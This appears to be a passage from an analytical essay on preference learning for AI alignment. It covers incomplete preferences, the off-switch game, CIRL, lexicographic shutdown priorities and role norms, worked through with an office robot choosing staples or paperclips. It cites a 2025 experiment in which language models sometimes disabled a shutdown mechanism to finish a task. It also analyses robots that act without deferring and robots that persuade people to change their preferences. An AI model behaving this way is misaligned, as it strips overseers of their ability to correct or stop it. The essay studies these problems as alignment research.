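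A suitable model of her answers must meet three requirements. If one trajectory is far better on every component, her most likely answer should be that she prefers it. If the two are equal on every component, it should be "equally good". If each is far better on some component, it should be "unranked".

The paper proves that no such model has a convex loss when there are two or more components. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the observed answer, and convexity would mean that any minimum found in training is the best one. The proof considers a line of comparisons between two trajectories. At one end, the first trajectory is far better on one component and far worse on another. In the middle, the two trajectories are equal, and at the other end their advantages are reversed.

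1. "Unranked" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there stays above 1/4 and its loss levels off. A convex function that levels off at both ends must be constant, so "unranked" has the same probability p along the whole line.
2. "Equally good" must be likelier than p in the middle, so p is below 1/2. It must also be less likely than p at the ends. If its probability levelled off above zero at either end, convexity would prevent it from being higher in the middle, so it must fall to zero at both ends.
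3. At the ends, the two preference answers therefore share a probability of 1 − p. Neither can exceed p, which is below 1/2, so both stay above zero. By the reasoning in step 1, both are constant.
4. Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the fourth is too. "Equally good" then has a probability of zero everywhere, including the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

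Training can therefore stop at a suboptimal solution. The paper's bound on the resulting error has one term that shrinks as data accumulate and another, proportional to how often people answer "unranked", that does not. With two components, a designer can avoid the second term by solving a finite number of convex problems. It is an open question whether an efficient method exists for three components.

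Their own model extends Bradley–Terry. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

- Prefers the first: half the sum of the differences in δ.
- Prefers the second: minus half that sum.
- Equally good: a constant, α.
- Unranked: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β.

The standard deviation is large when the first trajectory does much better on some components than on others. The parameter γ measures how readily such a conflict makes her decline to rank the pair, and β measures her general tendency to do so. We can apply the model to the office worker by using her rewards, divided by 10, at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 as the two components, and setting γ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

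| Batches | Prefers the first | Prefers the second | Equally good | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) or (50, 50) | 98% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| (51, 51) or (50, 50) | 24% | 19% | 35% | 21% |
| (50, 50) or (0, 90) | 19% | 7% | 19% | 54% |
| (90, 0) or (0, 90) | 4% | 4% | 7% | 85% |

The score for "unranked" has a weakness, which is that it responds to differences in size as well as in sign. If one trajectory is much better on one component and equal on the others, the components don't conflict, but the standard deviation is still large. Keeping γ small prevents "unranked" from becoming more likely than a preference then. But γ also has to be large enough to make "unranked" more likely than a preference when the components do conflict. Only models with two or three components can satisfy both conditions.

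### What the answers cannot reveal

Even with unlimited data of this kind, the robot could not learn exactly which pairs the office worker leaves unranked, because doubling the conflict between the components while halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. A worker with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and γ = 0.6 therefore gives each answer as often as one with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and γ = 0.3. The worker with the narrower range prefers seventy of each to ninety staples, which are worth at most 63 to her. The other worker cannot rank the two, because the staples are worth 81 to her at a weight of 0.1.

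The robot has to assume a value for γ. If that value is too high, the robot learns too narrow a range and may treat some unranked pairs as ranked. However, Drago and colleagues prove that, with two components, any behaviour that is best at some weighting of the learned components is also best at some weighting of the true ones. If the value is too low, the learned range is too wide, and the robot could give the first worker ninety staples when she would rather have seventy of each.

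With two components, the only other ambiguity is which component is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of components fit the same answers, which determine only the sum of the components. The robot can still find the behaviour that maximises this sum, but the guarantees for other trade-offs weaken with three components and disappear with four or more. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers can never reveal more than a few components.

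A designer could ask the person for more, such as a separate comparison on each component or a preference under a stated weighting. Either would remove much of the ambiguity, but the second requires the person to quantify trade-offs she may be unable to make. The designer must also know the number of components in advance, and finding the smallest number that fits a given partial ranking is NP-hard.

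### Deferring to a person with one utility function

Benavoli and colleagues also study how learning from choices affects the robot's tendency to defer. They model the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the human's message is a set of comparisons. The robot uses them to update its belief about her utility function, then proposes to replace the status quo with a new option. As before, it can act, do nothing or defer to her, and if she switches it off, the status quo remains.

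With one utility function, the results match those of the original game, including the result that a robot certain of the human's utility function should not defer to her if she makes errors. Forced choice makes a rational person look as if she makes errors. Suppose the robot has learned from the office worker's forced answers and is certain that θ = 0.5. The status quo is ninety staples, which the robot values at 45, and it proposes fifty of each, which it values at 50. It expects her to permit the change 92 per cent of the time, so it values deferring at about 49.6 and makes the change without asking. The robot counts each refusal as a mistake that leaves her 5 worse off, but at a weight of 0.3, which she also accepts, refusing leaves her 13 better off.

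The paper checks the one-utility results in 1,000 simulated cases. Each case used a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons generated from it. The robot then chose to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three robots that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer in some cases. Their decisions differed little, although one used an approximation that needed much less computation than the others.

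The theorem already implies that a robot without uncertainty never defers, so seeing this in the simulation adds little support. The more useful finding is that rough estimates of uncertainty work nearly as well as careful ones. The simulated people also had the kind of utilities that the robots' models assumed, which real people may not have.

A penalty for asking gives a robot less reason to defer. A robot that is certain of a rational person's utility function gains nothing by asking her, so even a tiny penalty makes it stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise anyone who wants to keep supervising a robot not to penalise its questions.

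### Deferring to a person with several

If people can say that options are unranked, the robot can learn several utility functions instead of one. In one demonstration, the method recovered two hidden functions from 100 choices, up to transformations that preserve each function's ranking. Each payoff in the game is then a list with one number per function. Benavoli and colleagues call an action dominated if another action has a better list, and they assume that the human keeps the status quo unless she prefers the change.

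| Human | Robot | Deferring, one utility function | Deferring, several utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | As good as the best alternative | Never dominated |
| Makes errors | Certain | Never optimal | Always dominated |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always optimal | Never dominated |
| Makes errors | Uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

"Never dominated" is a much weaker claim than "always optimal", though the paper describes the two sets of results as essentially equivalent. Suppose the robot knows that the office worker's weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, and it proposes to replace fifty of each with ninety staples. Making the change is worth 63 at one end of her range and 27 at the other. Doing nothing is worth 50 at both ends, and so is deferring, because she cannot rank the batches and so keeps what she has. None of the three dominates another, so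 the robot may defer to her but may equally well go ahead without asking. If asking reduced the value to her by even one unit, deferring would be worth 49 at both ends and doing nothing would dominate it.

The claim for an uncertain robot also appears false if the robot compares expected payoffs, as the rest of the game requires. Suppose a sealed box contains either 110 staples or 110 paperclips, with equal probability, and only the office worker knows which. The robot proposes to replace fifty staples and fifty paperclips with the box.

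| Contents | Change at θ = 0.3 | Change at θ = 0.7 | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 staples | +27 | −17 | Keep the split |
| 110 paperclips | −17 | +27 | Keep the split |
| Average | +5 | +5 | |

She cannot rank either possible batch against the split, so deferring never leads to a change. Making the change gains 5 on average at every weight in her range, so it dominates deferring.

The failure can also occur with a less unusual belief. Suppose the gains on two utility functions are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 1 on each function, while deferring is worth about 0.91. With only one utility function, deferring would be worth about 1.08.

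The paper's proof applies the one-utility argument to each function separately. This would work if her decision always produced the higher value on each function, but when the functions conflict, she keeps the status quo, which is worse on one of them. The claim still holds case by case, because no alternative beats the result of her decision once her utilities are known. Someone could therefore still defend the claim by rejecting expected reward at every weight as a standard, as the permissive answer to opaque sweetening does.

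The claim that deferring to someone who makes errors is always dominated also needs qualifying. If she permits the ninety staples half the time, the average result is 56.5 at a weight of 0.3 and 38.5 at 0.7. Neither ninety staples nor the even split beats that average at both weights. The claim does hold under E-admissibility, the paper's other criterion, because an average of two options is not the best of the three at any weight.

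### What her answer means when she has no preference

The original argument for deferring rests on the information in her decision. With one utility function, pressing the switch means that the change would make things worse. With several, it can also mean that she cannot rank the two options. When the robot proposes ninety staples in place of the even split, the possible answers tell it different things about her range:

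| Her answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Prefers the staples | All her weights are below 4/9 |
| Prefers the split | All her weights are above 4/9 |
| Cannot rank them | Her weights lie on both sides of 4/9 |
| Presses the switch, with no other way to refuse | At least some of her weights are above 4/9 |

The default for unranked options also affects whether deferring is worthwhile. If the robot changes nothing unless the human prefers the change, deferring is never worse than doing nothing, on any of her utility functions. If it makes the change unless she prefers the status quo, deferring is never worse than acting at once. A switch with only two positions must build in one of these defaults. A third answer, "I can't rank these", would let the robot use whichever default suits its belief. In the example with two normal variables, making the change unless she prefers the status quo is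 worth about 1.01 on each function, slightly more than acting at once.

This repairs the inequality, but it gives the robot discretion in the cases where she has no preference. She may object to a robot that replaces her paperclips whenever she doesn't say she prefers them. Keeping the status quo is more cautious, but it favours whatever is already in place and, as in the sealed box example, can leave her worse off by every standard she accepts.

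If the robot makes her choose instead, her pick may carry no information about which option is better for her. She might still want to make the choice herself, and on Ruth Chang's view she might commit herself to one of the options by choosing it. These reasons to let her decide do not come from the off-switch argument, in which her decision matters only for the information it gives the robot. A robot that maximises her reward has no informational reason to wait for an answer it expects to be arbitrary, so a designer who wants it to wait has to supply another reason.

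### Ranking the command above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose such a reason in the case of shutdown commands. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A robot that maximises a single utility function would do the same whenever finishing the task had higher utility than obeying.

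A bonus for obeying does not reliably solve this, because the value of the remaining work can exceed any fixed amount. If each batch is worth 50, a bonus of 120 is enough to stop a robot with two batches left to make, but not one with three. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but every plan in which the robot obeys would then have infinite value, so the robot could no longer tell a good batch from a bad one.

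The paper therefore uses a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares plans by whether they follow the current command, and it compares the value of the work only between plans that tie. This ordering violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, since no amount of work can make up for disobeying. It also keeps the robot from shutting itself down when nobody has asked it to, because the current command may be to stay on.

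Benavoli and colleagues suggest building this priority in, since a robot might not learn it from a person's comparisons. If the data don't record what the person had commanded at the time, the robot could instead learn a general preference for being on or off. With the priority built in, the robot obeys even if it is certain about her preferences or she has none. But its obedience no longer follows from the aim of serving her preferences, as it did in the off-switch game.

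Strict priorities are hard to combine with uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that a robot whose highest rule is never to kill anyone might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. It considers a shutdown command easier to handle, since the command is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot can mishear a command. If a robot built to make paperclips always prefers the plan with the higher probability of obeying, it will keep testing its microphone instead of making paperclips as long as another test raises that probability even slightly.

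## Whether a richer parameter is enough

Supporters of the original CIRL model could argue that it can handle plural, changing and conditional preferences with a larger θ, without becoming a different kind of game. The definition puts no limit on Θ, so θ can specify any reward function. For the ten office workers, θ could be a list of ten weights on paperclips and a rule for combining them. For a person whose tastes change, it could give a different weight for each month. If she wants the robot to keep a promise, the state can include the full history, so that the reward depends on whether the robot kept the promise.

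Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this. For any rule that scores complete histories, including the person's θ at each step, they can rewrite a problem with changing rewards as one with a single fixed reward. The new problem includes the history so far in its state and gives zero reward until the last step, when the reward is the score of the whole history. Every history gets the same total score as before, so the same policies are optimal.

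But the theorem starts from a scoring rule already chosen by somebody. In the earlier ten-round example, persuading a person to love paperclips scores best by her preferences at the time, while even splits score best by her original ones. A designer can write either rule as a fixed reward over histories, and a robot given the first would persuade her. A larger θ can therefore express the right answer, if there is one, but the robot can learn it only if somebody knows it.

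### Nobody observes the weights

In a CIRL game, the robot can learn θ because the human has observed it and acts on it. Suppose θ for a group contains each person's weight on paperclips and how much each person counts. Each person knows her own tastes, but nobody has observed how much anyone should count, so nobody's behaviour is evidence about it.

In the earlier group of three, two people have θ = 0.2 and the third has θ = 0.8. The robot is uncertain whether the third person's reward should count once or three times, and assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2.

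| How much the third person counts | (0, 90) | (50, 50) | (90, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 162 | 150 | 108 |
| Three times | 198 | 250 | 252 |
| Average of the two | 180 | 200 | 180 |

The robot makes the even split, and will keep doing so even after watching all three people for years, because nothing they do depends on which weight is right. If the designer had given the larger weight a probability below about 0.19, the robot would always make staples, and if above about 0.95, always paperclips. Evidence can correct a poor prior about one person's tastes, but it can't correct the designer's prior over the weights, so that prior permanently decides what the robot makes.

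If the designer asked an office manager to set the weights, the game would have one principal again, and the robot could learn from her. But the manager would be deciding how much her colleagues count, and another manager could decide differently. A person weighing her own earlier and later selves has a similar problem. If the robot asks her for the weights when she places an order at θ = 0.7, it learns only how much her earlier self thinks the later one should count.

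A shared θ also misdescribes people's motives, even when it includes Ben's tastes as well as Ana's. If the shared reward is the group's total, the model implies that everyone is trying to raise that total, but Ana exaggerated her taste for staples to raise her own reward.

### Preferences inside the state

A designer can also include θ in the state, so that a single reward function takes the person's current preferences as an input. Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of this approach. In the round in which the robot persuades her, θ changes from 0.5 to 1, and the reward function receives both values. On the most natural reading, it uses the value at the start of each round, so the robot maximises real-time reward and therefore persuades her. On the other reading, the model doesn't specify which value to use, so the designer still has to choose.

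The reward function can assign only one value to ninety paperclips in the later rounds, but her original and persuaded selves would assign different values. A complete description of both selves doesn't determine which value to use.

Another version lets the reward depend on the current task or instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that adds up such rewards across tasks has an incentive to steer people towards the tasks with higher rewards. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 90 for filling an order for ninety staples and 50 for filling an order for the even split. It then gains 40 whenever it persuades someone to switch from the even split to ninety staples.

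Their suggested remedy is to rank two histories only when the same instructions arrive at the same times in both. The robot would then fill each order as well as it could, without preferring one series of orders to another. It is unclear how to build this into a system at scale. The remedy also removes only an incentive to interfere, and a robot with no preference between two series of orders might still change someone's order arbitrarily.

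### What one number per outcome leaves out

That remedy requires incomplete preferences, which no single reward can represent, however large θ is. In the small-improvement test, the office worker preferred fifty-one of each to fifty of each, but could not rank ninety staples against either. A single reward would have to give ninety staples the same value as both options, which is impossible because she prefers one of them to the other.

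A designer could avoid this by rewarding the robot for choosing acceptably. A batch would score 1 if no other available batch beats it at every weight, and 0 otherwise. This reproduces her permitted choices, but fifty of each would score 1 on some occasions and 0 whenever fifty-one of each was also available. On those occasions, the reward would treat fifty of each and one of each as equally bad mistakes, because it would now measure whether the robot followed a rule rather than how much the person got.

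Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also can't take the past into account unless the state records it. Suppose a person wants her May and June batches to match and doesn't mind whether both are staples or both are paperclips. In June, the reward must be higher for whichever product the robot made in May, so the state must record which one it made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give keeping a promise as a more serious example, and they cite formal work by David Abel and others on which tasks such rewards can express.

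One extra fact in the state solves the matching problem. A designer who doesn't know which facts will matter could record the whole history, as in Carroll and colleagues' theorem, but θ then becomes very hard to learn. If one of three possible batches arrives each month, a year has 531,441 possible histories, and θ could give each one its own value. The person lives through only one of them. A function that assigns 1 to what she did and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour perfectly but cannot predict what she would want in any other year.

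Many utility functions are also too hard to maximise, or even to compute, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend compact structures such as reward machines, which keep track of a few relevant past events. Incomplete rankings involve the same trade-off. A list of every comparison a person would make or decline to make would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. The case for a different representation is therefore strongest where a few functions, such as the office worker's two weights, capture the gaps in her preferences.

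### What people would want on reflection

If people's actual preferences don't give the robot a single target, improved versions of those preferences might. The simplest way to improve them is to correct for missing information. Someone who orders paperclips without knowing that they rust would order staples if she knew, so the robot can serve that preference instead. This works well when the only problem is a missing fact.

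Other proposals idealise people much further. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is also based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together. It resembles ideal observer theory in philosophy, which holds that the right judgement is the one an ideal observer would make. Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows and perceives everything, while Richard Brandt's is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal.

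To learn what a person would want in such a state, the robot would have to start from her ordinary behaviour and remove her errors, so it would need to know which choices were errors. Someone who picks staples may like staples and choose well, or like paperclips and choose badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations does not even rule out the possibility that people systematically choose what they like least.

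Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. This assumption may rule out the absurd explanation, and it gives more weight to choices people made after longer thought. It is reasonable, but it comes from a view about what good reasoning is rather than from the choices themselves.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every attempt to clean up preferences needs such outside judgements. Economists have proposed correcting preferences for bias or ignoring choices that people make while addicted. Somebody still has to decide what full information includes and which conditions disqualify a choice, and a ranking of options doesn't answer either question. Kanwal and Tran's layers of preference raise a similar problem, because it is unclear which layer should have authority when they conflict, and therefore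 which one an idealised person would revise to fit the others.

Informed and reflective people probably would not all agree, either. Better information would settle some disputes, such as whether paperclips rust, but Ana and Ben could know everything about office supplies and still like different things. Moral disagreements matter more. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Marcus Arvan's argument that disagreement about moral principles persists among moral theorists as well as the public. Theorists have spent unusually long reflecting, so this is some evidence against convergence, but it is weak because no theorist is close to fully informed and people have sometimes come to agree, as they did in rejecting slavery.

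Even one person's reflection may have no single end point. In an earlier example, using paperclips moved a person's θ to 0.7 and using staples moved it to 0.3. An informed version of her would have tried both, but what she then wanted could depend on which she tried last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that drift, deliberate choice and transformative experiences can all change values without making them better informed. In those cases, idealising gives no reason to prefer the later values to the earlier ones.

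Yudkowsky anticipated disagreement, and his proposal has the machine act on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree. This is prudent, but it doesn't produce a single θ. If idealised people's weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the machine would have the same incomplete ranking as the undecided office worker.

### Whether there is a true θ to find

Philosophers also disagree about what would make a moral target correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or would conclude. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever would result from the right kind of reasoning or agreement. The dispute matters for how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and perhaps for how to weigh those of one person's different selves. It has little bearing on whether someone likes staples, since both sides can accept that she is the authority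 on that.

If realism is true, there may be a correct weight for the third office worker even though nobody has observed it. People's choices would then be evidence of that weight only to the extent that their moral judgement is reliable, which weakens the case for learning it from behaviour. This changes the off-switch game, because the human no longer knows the value of the robot's action by the correct standard. A robot confident in its own moral reasoning would have less reason to defer to her. Realism also doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, because a realist can hold that some goods are incommensurable.

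For a constructivist, the correct θ would be the result of a procedure, such as finding principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A robot cannot observe this result by watching people who have not gone through the procedure. It could predict the result, or help people carry out the procedure, but its help might influence the result. Some constructivists, following Kant, think that everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same basic principles. Others, following Hume, think the result depends on the values a person starts with, so two people could both reason correctly and reach different θs.

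*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that human preferences should not decide the most important matters, because they can drive societies towards dysfunction even when they are coherent and locally accepted. It proposes that an AI system instead aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would decide only conventions and the trade-offs that respect those limits.

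These fixed goals would protect some things from a majority vote. But a competent, honest and law-abiding robot could make staples, paperclips or an even split of the two, so the goals wouldn't settle how to weigh different people's preferences. In a democracy, the law also comes partly from aggregated preferences, so the goal of obeying the law still depends partly on them.

### Norms for a role

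Preferences remain the usual target in alignment research. Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences in their place. They collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, most of them about learning from human feedback. The sample therefore probably overstates how common the practice is in the field, and it misses the most recent work.

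Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. They argue that developers already do part of this without describing it that way. An annotator who judges whether a response follows instructions is applying a standard rather than reporting what she would enjoy reading, and the system learns that standard from her answers.

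The difference affects whose answers should count. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Pooling these answers makes sense if the developers want to measure enjoyment. But if they want to decide what the chatbot should do, they might give copyright holders a veto, because respecting other people can require taking their claims of ownership seriously.

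The paper describes the norms of a good general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant would not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without claiming that one is best. It would give her lasting values priority over a passing request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

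Norms can settle some questions that a larger θ leaves open. The office staff could agree that anyone may change an order until production starts. That rule determines whether the robot serves a person's θ of 0.7 or her later θ of 0.3, without weighing her earlier self against her later one. They could also agree to take turns choosing the batch, which requires no common scale of reward. For the group of three, one round of turns produces two batches of staples and one of paperclips, for a total reward of 432, while three batches of staples would total 486. Taking turns is therefore worse by the sum rule, but the staff need not accept the scale on which that sum depends.

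The paper also argues that agreed norms are more practical than a single system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. Planning for all of humanity would be computationally intractable, and no company capable of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. A system that follows norms has less to learn, and people can debate the norms without negotiating every detail of the system's design.

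People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated, and that people can use separate systems when these do little harm to others. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a complete ranking of outcomes. This seems right for minimal safety rules. But hypothetical agreement has the same problems as idealised preferences, because the result depends on who negotiates, what they know and what bargaining positions they start from.

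Wang objects that role norms can also leave options incommensurable. A good assistant should respect Diana's wish to stay on the couch and care about her health, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Wang concludes that the proposal is blocked for the same reason as other attempts to align a system with several values. The objection succeeds against anyone who wants to turn the norms into one score and maximise it. It has less force against the proposal itself, which includes a norm of informing the person and letting her decide when choices are hard. That norm doesn't help a self-driving car that has no time to ask, so designers of such systems still have to settle the conflict in advance.

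### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to change both what systems aim at and what they record about people. They argue that neither preference rankings nor written principles contain enough structure. A ranking that puts more scrolling above less could reflect enjoyment, addiction or a wish for company. A principle such as "be helpful" leaves open whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or only explain the ideas.

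Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which restricts what can count as a value and represents the reasons behind it. They describe four ways to build one:

- Limit what values can be about, for example by excluding things that people want only as a means to something else.
- Require a link to real practice, such as a community's acceptance of a norm or a moral situation that someone has worked through.
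- Test whether a value or norm does what values and norms are for, such as helping people with different interests live together.
- Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission or explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

The reasons matter when circumstances change. Suppose the office worker wants staples because auditors demand stapled documents. If the auditors start accepting electronic files, a robot with a record of this reason can stop making staples, while one that has only learned θ = 0.3 will continue. A supporter of CIRL could include the auditors' rules in the state and make the reward depend on them. But the designer would need to know beforehand that those rules mattered, and a record of the worker's reasons is one way to find out.

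The paper's main case study is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to when making the choice. Some who began by saying that the Bible forbids abortion came to focus on whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, from which the method selects the values that participants consider wisest.

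In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent said that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a collective decision about contested values, but it doesn't show that their values converged, since people can consider a vote fair and still disagree with its outcome. The interviews also filter out slogans and purely instrumental aims, so some of the apparent common ground may come from the method. The language model's questions may also have influenced people's answers.

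Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without deciding what they say. The comparison is only partly right, because a rule that excludes wealth as a value on the grounds that it is merely a means overrules someone who sincerely values wealth for itself, and judging which value is wiser is itself a moral judgement. A thick model makes its designer's assumptions easier to inspect, but it isn't neutral. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

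It also applies the idea to institutions. A platform may replace a person's wish for meaningful connection with a count of daily users, and investors may then replace that count with quarterly revenue. A larger θ in one assistant would not prevent this, because the company could still have reasons to train it on the number of users.

Preferences would remain useful under either proposal. Wang expects preference data to stay important because they are abundant and the alternatives depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic. But Wang doubts that letting people answer that options are incomparable would make such data reliable for whole populations, since people would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and from not knowing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also keep preferences, but as evidence of what people value rather than as the target itself. An office robot that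 follows agreed rules about turns and changed orders would still have to estimate θ to fill anyone's order well.
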